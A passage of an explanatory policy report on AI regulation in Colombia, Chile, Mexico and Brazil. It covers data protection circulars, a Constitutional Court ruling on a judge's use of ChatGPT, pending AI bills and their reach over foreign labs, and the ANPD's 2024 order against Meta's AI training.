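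- *Necessity*: no equally effective method may intrude less on privacy. The shop would probably fail here, because the order in dispute is usually enough.
- *Reasonableness*: the purpose must be legitimate under the constitution. Answering complaints is.
- *Proportionality in the strict sense*: the benefits must justify the cost to people's control over their data.

If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must also carry out and document a privacy impact study before designing and developing the system. The study must describe the processing, assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures against them. An organisation that cannot tell whether its processing will cause serious and irreversible harm must refrain from it or take precautions.

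Under another instruction, personal information does not become public data just because anyone can read it on the internet, and an organisation generally needs the person's prior, express and informed consent to process it. This is directly relevant to frontier labs, which train models on enormous collections of web pages without asking the people mentioned there.

The law firm Dentons noted in *New External Circular No. 002 issued by the SIC* (2024) that circulars do not have the status of law. But Law 1581 empowers the SIC to instruct organisations on how to bring their data processing into line with the statute, and the SIC can sanction private companies that break it. A company that ignored the circular would therefore face a charge of violating Law 1581, with the circular as evidence of what the law requires. The SIC refers cases against public bodies to the Procuraduría, the office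 that disciplines officials.

The company would have a defence against some of the instructions. Law 1581 does not mention impact studies, and a regulator cannot add to it by circular because it is a statutory law, a special category that Colombia's constitution reserves for matters such as fundamental rights. The SIC would probably reply that organisations must already be able to prove they protect data, a duty called "demonstrated responsibility", and that a careful organisation proves it with an impact study. That argument seems reasonable for high-risk systems, but it would be weaker against a company that had assessed its risks in some other documented way.

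### A judge who asked ChatGPT

A mother whom the Constitutional Court calls Blanca sued her autistic son's health insurer to make it waive co-payments, pay for transport to his therapies and guarantee comprehensive treatment. She used a *tutela*, a fast procedure in which anyone can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. On appeal, a labour judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about autistic children's right to health, and copied the questions and answers into the reasoning of the ruling.

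In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the Constitutional Court examined whether the judge in the case had violated due process. It found no violation, because the judge had reasoned through and reached the decision before turning to ChatGPT, so the chatbot had not replaced the judge. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because a judge who asked the chatbot first and wrote the legal reasoning afterwards could produce much the same document.

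The Court nevertheless set conditions on judges' use of generative AI. Judges must disclose that they used it, explain what for, verify the output, protect the personal data in the file and take responsibility for the result. They may not leave the reasoning or the decision to the system. The Court also ordered the Judiciary Council, which administers the courts, to circulate the ruling to every judicial office. The council's guide (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024) is part of its response, and in December 2024 it adopted guidelines on AI for the whole judiciary.

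OpenAI was not a party, and the Court imposed no duty on it. A judge can follow every condition without any change to ChatGPT, for example by leaving out the child's name and checking each answer against the statutes.

### The AI bills

Petro's science and ICT ministers filed the government's AI bill, Minciencias' *Por medio de la cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), in Congress on 28 July 2025. Senado de la República's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 442* (2025) shows that a bill with almost the same title had reached a committee report earlier that year. The new version, number 043 of 2025 in the Senate, would have sorted AI systems by risk and created an authority to supervise them. Mesa Multiactor, a group with members from government, the courts and technology companies, cited a Universidad de los Andes count of 28 pending AI-related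 bills in its comments on one of them.

Petro asked Congress to treat the bill as urgent, and the sixth committees of both houses, which handle technology, jointly appointed rapporteurs (Congreso de la República, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley número 43*, 2025). Senator Pedro Flórez Porras and Representative Gerson Montaño Arizala recommended the bill to the committees (*Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 043*, 2025), but the committees never debated it. Colombian bills need four approvals, one in committee and one on the floor in each house. An ordinary bill lapses if it has not won the first by the end of the legislative year, and this one lapsed on 19 June 2026.

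Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reported that the technology industry's association had asked Congress to shelve the AI bill, arguing that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4 per cent of those use AI. Those figures are a good reason to spare small companies most of the paperwork, but a weak reason to have no rules for the large foreign suppliers. Some of the cost of such rules would still reach small customers through prices.

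One bill on AI did get through all four debates. It updates the school subject of technology and computing to include AI, programming and data science. New proposals to regulate AI arrived as soon as the next Congress opened on 20 July. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2026) lists four, with their status on 6 August 2026:

| Bill | Sponsors | Stated aim | Status on 6 August 2026 |
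|---|---|---|---|
| 025/2026, Chamber | Aída Quilcué, Alfredo Mondragón and others | Promote AI research, infrastructure and adoption in an ethical and responsible way | Waiting for rapporteurs |
| 065/2026, Senate | John Amaya Rodríguez | Set general rules for developing, selling, using and supervising AI systems in Colombia | Waiting for referral to committee |
| 125/2026, Senate | Esteban Quintero Cardona, Juan Fernando Caicedo and others | Reconcile AI with stable employment | Waiting for referral to committee |
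| 138/2026, Senate | Ana Paola Agudelo García, Manuel Virguez Piraquive and others | Guide the development, adoption and responsible use of AI | Waiting for referral to committee |

The first of these largely repeats the government's lapsed bill and adds principles on local knowledge and free competition, a lawyer at Garrigues told Semana (*Más controles o más innovación*, 2026). Bill 138 shares its title with a 2025 proposal that two senators defended in *Informe de Ponencia para Primer Debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 042* (Guevara Villabón and Quintero Cardona, 2025). The bill on work comes from the right-wing party Centro Democrático, whose *Armonización de la inteligencia artificial para el trabajo* (2026) lists the 2018 and 2019 policy papers as background in its table of contents but not CONPES 4144, the national AI policy. That policy therefore seems to carry little weight even with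 legislators who write about AI.

None of the four stated aims mentions general-purpose models or foreign developers. Bill 065 would probably cover a lab that sells subscriptions in Colombia, since it deals with commercialisation there, but it refers to systems "in Colombia", so whether it covers training abroad would be open to dispute. A risk-based law like the lapsed bill would affect a lab mostly through its customers' requests for documentation, as with Brazil's PL 2338.

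The Senate's sixth committee now includes Flórez Porras, who defended the old government bill, as well as Amaya, Quintero and Carlos Guevara Villabón, a co-author of the rival 2025 bill. They could merge their texts or block one another. Members of Congress have set up a cross-party commission on digital matters, which wants a single position on AI, with rules that are proportionate to risk and don't automatically copy foreign regulatory models. In early October two of the bills, 025 and 065, were still in progress, according to Lozano. Bills that have not passed a first debate by June 2027 will lapse, as the last one did.

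### What the new government has done

President Abelardo de la Espriella took office on 7 August 2026 and has so far promoted AI without proposing to regulate it. In September he announced that AI would become state policy and that Colombia would be Latin America's first "AI-native" country. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) reports that he named David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, as his unpaid principal adviser on AI and asked for help in building a smaller, more efficient state. Vélez's team is to present a plan that could replace CONPES 4144. GDA's *MinTIC pide acelerar adopción de la IA* (2026) reports that the ICT minister, Alexandra Falla, urged faster adoption, also in September.

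Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla of the law firm Serrano Martínez told Semana in August that the government would probably not support the refiled bill as it stood, because such rules could harm the sector. This was a private lawyer's forecast, and De la Espriella could still back a lighter text. However, El Espectador's *El Congreso entra en su recta final* (2026) reported in November that he had other priorities for the end of the congressional session, including a fiscal adjustment law and an antiterrorism statute. The most concrete step on AI has been a draft guide to its use in public contracting, described in El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026).

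### What a foreign lab must obey

Law 1581 applies to personal data processing on Colombian territory. It applies to companies established elsewhere only where international rules or treaties make Colombian law binding on them. Unlike Brazil's LGPD, it has no clause covering foreign companies simply because they serve people in the country.

The law nevertheless covers much of what a lab's Colombian users type. If a woman in Medellín describes her illness to a chatbot, the app collects that information on a phone in Colombia, and the SIC has treated this kind of collection by foreign platforms as processing in the country. The lab would need her informed consent and have to answer her requests to see, correct or delete the data.

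The SIC's claim to jurisdiction is weakest over training, because a lab that copied a Colombian news site onto a server in Virginia can argue that it processed no data in Colombia. Yet the circular's strictest instruction, on consent for data found online, applies to this kind of collection. Congress could extend the statute's reach, but only by passing another statutory law, which requires an absolute majority in both houses within one legislative year and then review by the Constitutional Court.

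The SIC can reach further through a lab's Colombian customers. A second circular, Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio's *Circular Externa No. 002 de 2025* (2025), gives instructions for transfers of technology that processes personal data. A bank that licensed a lab's model might well fall under it and would then need contract terms and technical information from the lab. The lab could probably satisfy Law 1581 for its own Colombian accounts with a consent screen, a privacy notice in Spanish and a working channel for deletion requests, none of which requires changing the model.

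## What have Chile and Mexico proposed?

Neither Chile nor Mexico has a general AI law, so neither country's proposals bind a foreign lab yet. Chile is further along. Its Chamber of Deputies has passed a bill that follows the European Union's AI Act, but on 4 December 2026 President José Antonio Kast's government asked the Senate to replace it with a much lighter text. Mexican legislators have filed many bills but have not passed a general one, partly because they disagree about whether the constitution already lets the federal Congress regulate AI.

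### How Chile's bill came about

Eight deputies, whose parties ranged from the Communists to the Christian Democrats, filed Chile's first general AI bill on 24 April 2023, according to Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024). The OECD policy database entry *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026) describes a plan for a national AI commission, risk classes and authorisation procedures. Aisén Etcheverry (2024), then science minister, told a business audience that the committee in charge heard about 100 experts over eight months and that a Senate working group consulted more than 100 others.

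President Gabriel Boric's government then wrote its own bill, number 16.821-19, which began its passage on 7 May 2024, according to the Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024). The new bill kept the earlier one's risk classes but dropped the need for authorisation. Companies would classify their own systems, and a regulator would check them afterwards. Deputies merged the two bills, and the Chamber passed the merged bill in the second half of 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

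### Four tiers of risk

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers according to their use. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reports that, at the launch, the government distinguished an algorithm meant to influence emotions from one that recommends music. An expert council would help define which systems belong in each tier. The fines below come from the 2024 text, and the dollar amounts use the exchange rate of early December 2026.

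| Tier | Examples | What the company would owe | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, live facial recognition in public places | It may not offer or use the system, apart from narrow exceptions | 20,000 UTM (1.4 million dollars) |
| High | Systems for education, employment, health and public order | Risk management, sound data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security | 10,000 UTM (0.7 million dollars) |
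| Limited | Chatbots that talk to the public | It must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 5,000 UTM (0.35 million dollars) |
| No evident risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific | None |

Chile's proposal has no separate tier for general-purpose models, so a lab's duties would depend on the product in which its model appears. The EU and Brazil's PL 2338, by contrast, both add duties for developers of powerful models, regardless of how customers use them. If a Chilean clinic bought software that uses an American model to rank patients by urgency, the software would be high-risk, and most of the duties would fall on the clinic and the company that sells the software. The same model in a general chatbot would probably be a limited-risk system. The lab could then comply with a one-line on-screen notice, without testing the model for dangerous abilities or describing its training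 data.

The bill would therefore do very little to change how frontier models behave in Chile. Its most relevant provision for a lab is the ban on systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour. A regulator might apply that ban to a companion chatbot that encouraged a user to self-harm, but it would first have to show that the system belongs in the top risk tier. The lab would reply that it had designed the product for conversation.

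### Whether the bill covers a lab abroad

Article 2 of the 2024 text covers any provider that puts an AI system on the market or into service in Chile. It also covers providers and deployers domiciled abroad when people use the system's output in Chile. Being domiciled in Chile is a condition of coverage only for local deployers, importers, distributors and representatives.

The government's clause is broader than CNN Chile's description, in which every company covered is domiciled in Chile. If deputies kept the clause, the law would cover a lab in San Francisco as soon as Chileans used its chatbot, or if a foreign consultancy used its model to write a report for a Chilean client. But the clause on output deals with systems and does not mention collecting training data abroad, so whether Chilean law governs the model's training would be open to dispute, as under Brazil's bill.

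The 2024 text exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market. It also exempts components shared under a free and open-source licence, unless a company sells them as part of a system in one of the higher tiers. A lab that only publishes a model's weights would probably have no duties under the text. Those would fall on whoever used the weights to build a high-risk product.

### A regulator that is not yet at work

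The Chilean government's AI bill would let the country's future data protection agency impose sanctions, but the agency's founding statute may not take effect until December 2027. If the bill had passed quickly, the agency would have begun work with two new laws to enforce and no experience with either. CNN Chile reports that the agency would audit high-risk systems as well as impose fines.

The bill's highest fine is the same regardless of a company's revenue. A frontier lab could pay it easily, but it could force a Chilean start-up to close, and start-ups are the companies the government says it wants to encourage.

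### Criticisms from industry and from rights advocates

Technology companies object that the bill imports European rules into a country that builds few AI systems. They say a small developer would have to pay for lawyers and documentation before it had any customers, and could not be sure of its tier until the expert council had finished its work. The Boric government replied that it had consulted industry in a working group, which the slides *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025) list alongside groups for parliamentary advisers and Senate experts. It also pointed to the bill's controlled testing spaces and special measures for smaller firms. These measures address cost better than uncertainty about tiers, which would last until the council and the ministry had settled the lists.

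Academics also doubted the merged bill's design. Soon after it reached the Senate, two lawyers and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica published *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critical analysis of the bill's "tensions and limitations".

Rights advocates, by contrast, argue that companies will place their own systems in a low tier, that exceptions for the police weaken the ban on live facial recognition, and that the fines are too small to deter a large firm. Supporters of the bill answer that the data protection agency can correct wrong classifications and that the exceptions are narrow. To make those corrections, the agency would first have to recruit inspectors who can recognise a wrong classification.

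The 2024 text of Chile's bill also caused a dispute over copyright. It would have let anyone copy lawfully published works for large-scale statistical analysis, without permission or payment, as long as this was not a cover for exploiting the works. Musicians and writers objected that foreign AI companies could use their work for free. Defenders replied that Chilean universities and start-ups could never negotiate licences with thousands of rights holders. Brazil's Senate sided with artists on the same question.

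### The Kast government's replacement

Kast took office in March 2026. T13 reported that in August his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" because it focused on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. In October she promised a more flexible law without risk categories. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) quotes her as wanting to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels". She also told the journalist Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma and that fear paralyses. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training in response.

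Specialists warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). Lincolao's reply about a false dilemma does not fully answer this concern. A lighter law can protect people well if other laws provide the safeguards, but the most important of these, the new data protection statute, faced a possible delay of its own.

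Some of the resistance to Lincolao's draft inside the government was over a tax benefit that would have let technology companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income at once, instead of over several years. Cooperativa.cl reported objections to the benefit's cost to the treasury. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) attributed the benefit's rejection to Finance Minister Jorge Quiroz's team.

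Chile's replacement AI bill reached the Senate on Friday 4 December, the committee's deadline for amendments. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It focuses on the state's use of AI and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. The government left the use of copyrighted works and the tax incentives for later debate.

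Removing the tiers and the separate fines would change more than the promise of no prior authorisation, because Boric's bill did not require authorisation either. A foreign lab would still answer to Chile's consumer, data protection and criminal laws, but no authority could fine it for breaking an AI rule as such. Senators would also have to decide where to put the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation, which are currently in the highest tier.

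The emphasis on the state could still affect labs that sell to it. In November, Lincolao defended a government agreement with OpenAI against fears that the company would receive public data. According to T13's *Lincolao descarta que acuerdo con Open AI implique riesgo* (2026), she attributed these fears to a poor understanding of how public bodies work with frontier labs. Chile's purchasing rules allow ministries to set conditions in such agreements, even without an AI law.

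The government's replacement text remains an amendment until senators vote for it. The committee could accept it, reject it or combine it with the existing bill. If the Senate changes the bill, it goes back to the Chamber, and if deputies reject the changes, a joint committee has to look for a compromise. Those deputies took their seats in March 2026, so the 2025 vote is a poor guide to what they would accept.

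The separate deepfake bill, which deputies approved in general in July, is more likely to place specific obligations on a lab that offers image or voice generation. According to Cooperativa.cl, it sets requirements for platforms and content creators. It still needs approval in detail and then a Senate vote to become law.

### Why Mexico may need a constitutional amendment

Article 73 of Mexico's constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, and AI is not among them. The country's 32 states, including the capital, keep the subjects not listed. Congress can pass a federal law on a subject that belongs to the federation alone, or a general law on a subject that the constitution divides between the federation and the states. A general law sets out the tasks of each level of government.

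In a July 2025 working document, a special commission on AI in Mexico's Senate proposed a general law on AI. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) reports that the commission wanted to first amend article 3 of the constitution, which deals with education, and article 73. The change to article 73 would expressly empower Congress to legislate on AI and to divide responsibilities between the federation and the states. The commission calculated that legislators would then have to adjust 17 other laws.

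Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026), a radio station's reprint of a column from the magazine *Proceso*, argues that no constitutional amendment is necessary, because section XVII of article 73 has let Congress legislate on information and communication technologies since 2013. That power can cover chatbots even though nobody had them in mind then, just as the federal power over commerce covers online shopping, which nobody foresaw in 1917. The columnist cites a Supreme Court precedent that allows constitutional terms to take in new realities. On this view, a general law would be a mistake, because it can only divide a power that the constitution already shares.

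The columnist adds that states should punish crimes people commit with AI but not regulate the models themselves. The column argues that one model answers users in Mérida, Paris and India at once, so having 32 definitions and 32 authorities would be absurd. This argument is good for training but weaker for filters and age checks, which a company can vary by place.

Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, argues for a general law based on cooperation between the federation and the states, because AI can affect fundamental rights. State governments run schools, hospitals and police forces, and a purely federal law might not reach their use of AI. The two positions can be reconciled, since Congress could probably regulate developers under section XVII as it stands and would need the amendment mainly to give the states duties of their own.

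Companies in Mexico can challenge a statute through an *amparo*, a suit that asks a federal court to protect them from an unconstitutional law. If Congress regulated AI without a constitutional amendment, a foreign lab could use an *amparo* to argue that Congress had no power to do so. The lab might well lose, but the case could delay enforcement.

### The votes an amendment needs

Several Mexican legislators have proposed a constitutional amendment on AI, which would need two thirds of the votes in each federal chamber and the approval of a majority of state legislatures. The Cámara de Diputados' *Anexo II* (2025), an issue of the lower house's gazette, lists a bill by Iraís Reyes de la Torre of the opposition party Movimiento Ciudadano to add a section to article 73. In August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of the governing party Morena in the lower house, proposed rewriting section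 XVII of that article so that Congress could legislate on AI, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026).

A year earlier, Jiménez had proposed a federal law on the "ethical, sovereign and inclusive" development of AI without seeking an amendment first (Cámara de Diputados, *Anexo II-1-2*, 2025). Her change of approach suggests that Morena's leaders no longer want to rely on the existing power.

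President Claudia Sheinbaum has already lost one constitutional vote that involved AI. The government's presentation of her electoral reform lists AI as one of ten subjects (Gobierno de México, *Reforma Electoral*, 2026). The Chamber of Deputies rejected the reform on 11 March (Juárez Gámiz, *Entre consultas, reducción de tiempos y lo irregulable*). It received 259 of the 334 votes it needed, after Morena's two allied parties withheld support (El Cronista, *Claudia Sheinbaum pierde su gran apuesta*).

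That defeat is weak evidence that an AI amendment would fail. The small allies had strong reasons to resist the electoral reform because it would have cut party funding and changed how parties win seats. An AI amendment that only gave Congress a new power would not threaten anyone's seat. In September, a caucus in the Chamber promised to support Sheinbaum's call for regulation once the constitutional reform had passed, according to La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

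### The bills in Mexico

Mexico's federal legislators have filed dozens of AI bills since 2020, mainly to amend the constitution, create comprehensive AI statutes, or make small changes to existing laws on matters such as fraud, deepfakes or work. State legislatures have considered even more. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) counted about 200 state proposals in August, of which 39 had passed. Only two states had defined AI.

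The Senate commission's draft has attracted the most attention, but in July 2026 it had yet to become a formal bill. El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial* describes it as a proposal that the Senate presented after ten months of consultation. El Economista, however, reports that the commission announced on 21 April that it was ready to file a bill, then said on 30 April that it was still preparing one, along with a national plan. The session ended that week.

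It uses risk tiers much like Chile's, and the parts that could affect a foreign developer are these:

- Cognitive manipulation and social scoring would be among the prohibited uses.
- High-risk systems would face stricter controls, and limited-risk applications would have transparency duties. Everything else would stay under the ordinary rules for each activity.
- Infringements would fall into three classes: minor, serious and very serious.
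- The very serious class would include political or electoral manipulation with AI for anti-democratic ends, and operating autonomous systems that can cause serious harm to people.

The provision on autonomous systems could matter most to frontier labs, which now sell agents that work for hours without supervision. If an authority applied it to any system that can cause serious harm, it could cover a general-purpose agent that has never caused any. Legislators probably have weapons or vehicles in mind, but a final text would have to make that clear. A lab could deal with the draft's rules on manipulation and sexual deepfakes through refusals and filters.

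Senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz of Morena filed a separate bill, the National Law to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence, on 11 February 2026. According to El Economista, it would cover the public and private sectors and create a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would write the criteria for assessing systems' impact and would classify the systems, which Chile's bill would let labs do themselves. Article 43 would allow fines in proportion to the effects of the infringement and the benefit the offender gained.

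Article 43's effect on a foreign lab would depend on which benefit the agency counts. A lab's profit from Mexican subscriptions may be small, but its worldwide gain from a model it trained in breach of a Mexican rule could be very large. The bill's title refers to the use of AI, so a lab could argue that only conduct in Mexico counts. The Senate sent the bill to committees, and it had not passed by July.

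Mexican deputy Claudia Rivera Vivanco of Morena asked her colleagues to start committee work on another bill, with transparency and anti-corruption rules, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. In November, deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing a separate one. An academy of communication specialists helped with that bill and sent the Senate 58 suggestions on the Senate's own project, as Quadratín Querétaro's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026) reported on 24 November.

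*Regulación de la IA en México* (2026), a guest column in El Financiero, praised the Mexican initiative for including neurorights, which protect a person's brain data and mental privacy, and for trying to build a federal system that avoids fragmentation. Neither has much to do with how a lab trains or tests a model.

### The president's position and the national plans

Sheinbaum supports regulation but has talked mainly about children and platforms. In June she called for a broad national discussion about the role of the state and society (El Imparcial, *Sheinbaum plantea discutir el uso de inteligencia artificial y regulación de plataformas*, 2026). She was particularly concerned about excessive screen time and AI use among young people (Pulso San Luis, *Sheinbaum propone debate para regular IA en México*, 2026). By July she was preparing a proposal on minors. Such rules could affect chatbots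 sooner than a general law, because lawmakers would not first have to decide who classifies every AI system in the country.

Mexico's government under Enrique Peña Nieto published a national AI strategy in 2018, among the first in the world, and later that year issued principles and an impact assessment guide for federal agencies that use AI. None of these documents imposed duties on private developers, and the next government abandoned the strategy. In September 2026, specialists complained that the country still had no national vision of the role it wanted to play in AI, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA entre alertas* (2026).

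According to the same news story, Congress's target for a general law was the end of 2026. HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) reported that senators were still discussing the need for one with experts in late October. The current session ends on 15 December, and the next begins in February 2027. Voters elect a new Chamber of Deputies that June, which leaves the present deputies one ordinary session before the campaign.

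### What already applies in Mexico

Mexico's Congress has passed binding AI rules for particular activities, including the cloning of artists' voices and images and the use of algorithms to manage workers on digital platforms. The cloning rule could directly affect a foreign lab that offers a voice generator to Mexican users. Otherwise, foreign labs are subject to general laws such as the 2025 data protection law. Mexican companies that sell AI services in Europe must also follow EU rules, so some may know those requirements before Mexico has a general AI law. Sofía Pérez Gasqué, who heads the software industry's association, told El Economista that Mexico would have an AI law.

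| | Chile: bill in the Senate | Chile: government replacement | Mexico: Senate commission draft | Mexico: Ruiz Ruiz bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | In the 2024 text, providers on the Chilean market or whose output people use in Chile; local deployers, importers and distributors | Mainly public bodies; companies may develop and use AI without prior authorisation | AI systems according to risk | Public and private sectors |
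| What a foreign developer would owe | Disclosure for a chatbot; documentation and controls for a high-risk system | What sectoral and general laws already require | No prohibited uses; transparency or stricter controls according to risk | Compliance with the agency's classification and impact criteria |
| Who enforces | Data protection agency in the 2024 text | Existing authorities | Federal and state authorities, once the constitution divides their powers | New National Artificial Intelligence Agency |
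| Maximum fine | 20,000 UTM, about 1.4 million dollars | Set by other laws | Three classes of infringement | In proportion to the effects and the benefit gained |
| Stage in December 2026 | Committee approved it in general in November; full Senate next | Government filed it on 4 December as an amendment | Under discussion; no vote | In committee since February; no vote |

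## Can data protection law change how a foreign model is trained?

Data protection law can change which data a foreign company uses for training, and Brazil has already applied it that way. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' personal data. About two months later it let Meta resume, after the company promised clearer notice and an easier way to refuse. The LGPD already covered the practice, so the ANPD did not need an AI law. The LGPD gives regulators much less control over web pages that a lab copied abroad years ago, or over personal details already contained in a finished model.

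### How the law reaches a training set

Suppose a woman in Recife describes her illness and her search for work on a public web page. A lab's crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, collects her page along with billions of others. The lab removes duplicates and low-quality pages and trains a model on the rest. The LGPD applies as soon as the crawler copies her page, because copying and storing it counts as processing personal data.

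Article 3 of the LGPD applies wherever the company has its headquarters and wherever it keeps the data, provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

- the processing takes place in Brazil;
- its purpose is to offer goods or services to people in Brazil, or to process data about people who are there; or
- the company collected the data in Brazil, which means that the person was there at the time.

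The wording favours the woman in Recife, who was in Brazil when the lab copied her page. The lab could answer that its crawler collected pages regardless of where their authors lived, and that all the copying happened in the United States. That defence is much weaker for posts or conversations on the company's own service, because the company offers it to Brazilians and usually knows which country they are in.

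The company then needs one of the legal grounds that the LGPD lists. Consent is impractical for a crawler, so companies usually rely on "legitimate interest". This ground allows processing for a legitimate purpose in a concrete situation, if the company uses only the data it strictly needs and respects people's rights and reasonable expectations. It does not cover sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. Ordinary posts often contain such information, and a company that trains on billions of them cannot reliably filter it out.

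If the ANPD doubts that the ground is valid, it can open an inspection and, in urgent cases, issue a preventive measure. At the end of a full case, article 52 allows it to:

- warn the company or publicise the violation;
- fine it, once or daily, up to the LGPD's cap of 50 million reais per violation;
- order it to block or delete the data concerned; and
- suspend the database or the processing for up to six months, renewable once, or prohibit the activity partly or completely.

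The ANPD can suspend or prohibit processing as a penalty only if it has already imposed a lighter one, such as a fine, in the same case. That could take years, while a lab may finish training a model in a few months. The preventive measure is therefore the ANPD's most useful power against training, because it can take effect before the lab has used the data.

### The ANPD's order against Meta

Meta's new privacy policy took effect on 26 June 2024, according to the law firm Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*. It allowed the company to train generative AI on public posts, photographs and captions from its platforms. Meta relied on legitimate interest, so it could use the posts of anyone who did not object. Earlier that month, it had postponed a similar plan in the European Union at the Irish regulator's request.

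Within a week, on 2 July, the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the relevant part of the policy and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) for each day of non-compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The order covered every Meta product. People who do not use Meta's platforms can still appear in a friend's photograph, and Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024) reports that the order protected them too.

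Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD director who wrote the vote, found "strong indications" against Meta's processing, and Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) quoted the passage with approval. The ANPD's main concerns were that Meta had probably chosen the wrong legal ground, had told users too little, had made it too hard for them to object, and had not protected children's data. These were preliminary findings, not a final ruling that Meta had broken the law.

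None of the concerns depended on what Meta's models produced. Lima and Augustini, in *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, argue that the LGPD's principles, including good faith, necessity and transparency, apply from the moment a company designs a generative AI system. The ANPD could therefore act without showing that a chatbot had revealed anyone's personal data. This helps a regulator considerably, because reading a privacy policy is much easier than proving what a model has memorised.

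The daily fine alone was too small to worry Meta. If the LGPD's cap of 50 million reais applied to it, Meta would have reached the cap only after disobeying for a thousand days. The greater risk for the company was an escalating dispute in one of its largest markets.

### Meta's response and the terms of its return

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider its order. On 10 July the agency upheld the order but gave Meta more time to prove compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta, which had called the order a step backwards for innovation, then switched off generative AI features in Brazil. It also held back its AI assistant there, which the news site TRPlane called a significant setback for the company. The assistant reached Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico that month but did not arrive in Brazil until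 October.

The order banned training on Brazilians' data but not the assistant, which Meta could have offered with a model it had already trained. Meta may have withdrawn the features out of legal caution, because an assistant also collects what people type. It may also have wanted Brazilians to notice what they had lost because of the regulator's decision. Either motive could explain the withdrawal, so it does not show how much the order prevented Meta from doing.

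The ANPD lifted the measure on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*, the plan included notifications to Facebook and Instagram users, a more precise privacy notice and information about the right to object. Meta began sending the notices by email and in its apps on 3 September, and users could refuse the use of their data, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

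| | Policy of June 2024 | Terms after 30 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Changes to the general privacy policy | Emails and in-app notifications, with a more precise privacy notice |
| Objecting | Possible, but the ANPD found the obstacles excessive | Simpler form, also open to people without an account |
| Children and adolescents | No adequate safeguards, in the ANPD's preliminary view | No training on the data of under-18s while the ANPD's case continued |
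| Default for adults | Meta could use public posts unless the person objected | Unchanged |

Brazilian users gained useful information and a workable way to refuse, but not a right to be asked first. The ANPD did not order Meta to delete or retrain any existing model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* follows the case through the suspension, the refusal to reconsider and the compliance plan. It lists an accessible right to opt out, meaningful transparency, sensitive data and children's data among the main issues. The outcome suggests that the ANPD will tolerate legitimate interest as a ground for training if the company informs people properly and lets them refuse.

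The case is a strong precedent for companies that own large social platforms, such as Meta, Google and xAI, whose X network supplies data for its models. It is a weaker one for OpenAI or Anthropic. The ANPD could apply the same reasoning to their users' conversations, but most of the text used to train their models probably came from elsewhere.

### What the ANPD has done since

The ANPD has since turned to automated decisions and chatbot output. Article 20 of the LGPD gives people the right to request a review of decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. The ANPD's *Nota Técnica 12* explains that the agency consulted the public on AI because it must regulate this article and because people have little specialist knowledge of the subject. Rules under Article 20 would mostly affect banks, employers and other firms that use AI to make decisions, and would have little effect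 on a lab's training data.

In January 2026, after complaints about sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok, the ANPD published a technical note identifying risks in the personal data behind such systems and in the synthetic content they generate. Its inspectors had repeatedly tested the platform. By that reasoning, a fake image of a real person can be a data protection matter even if the original photograph was lawfully online.

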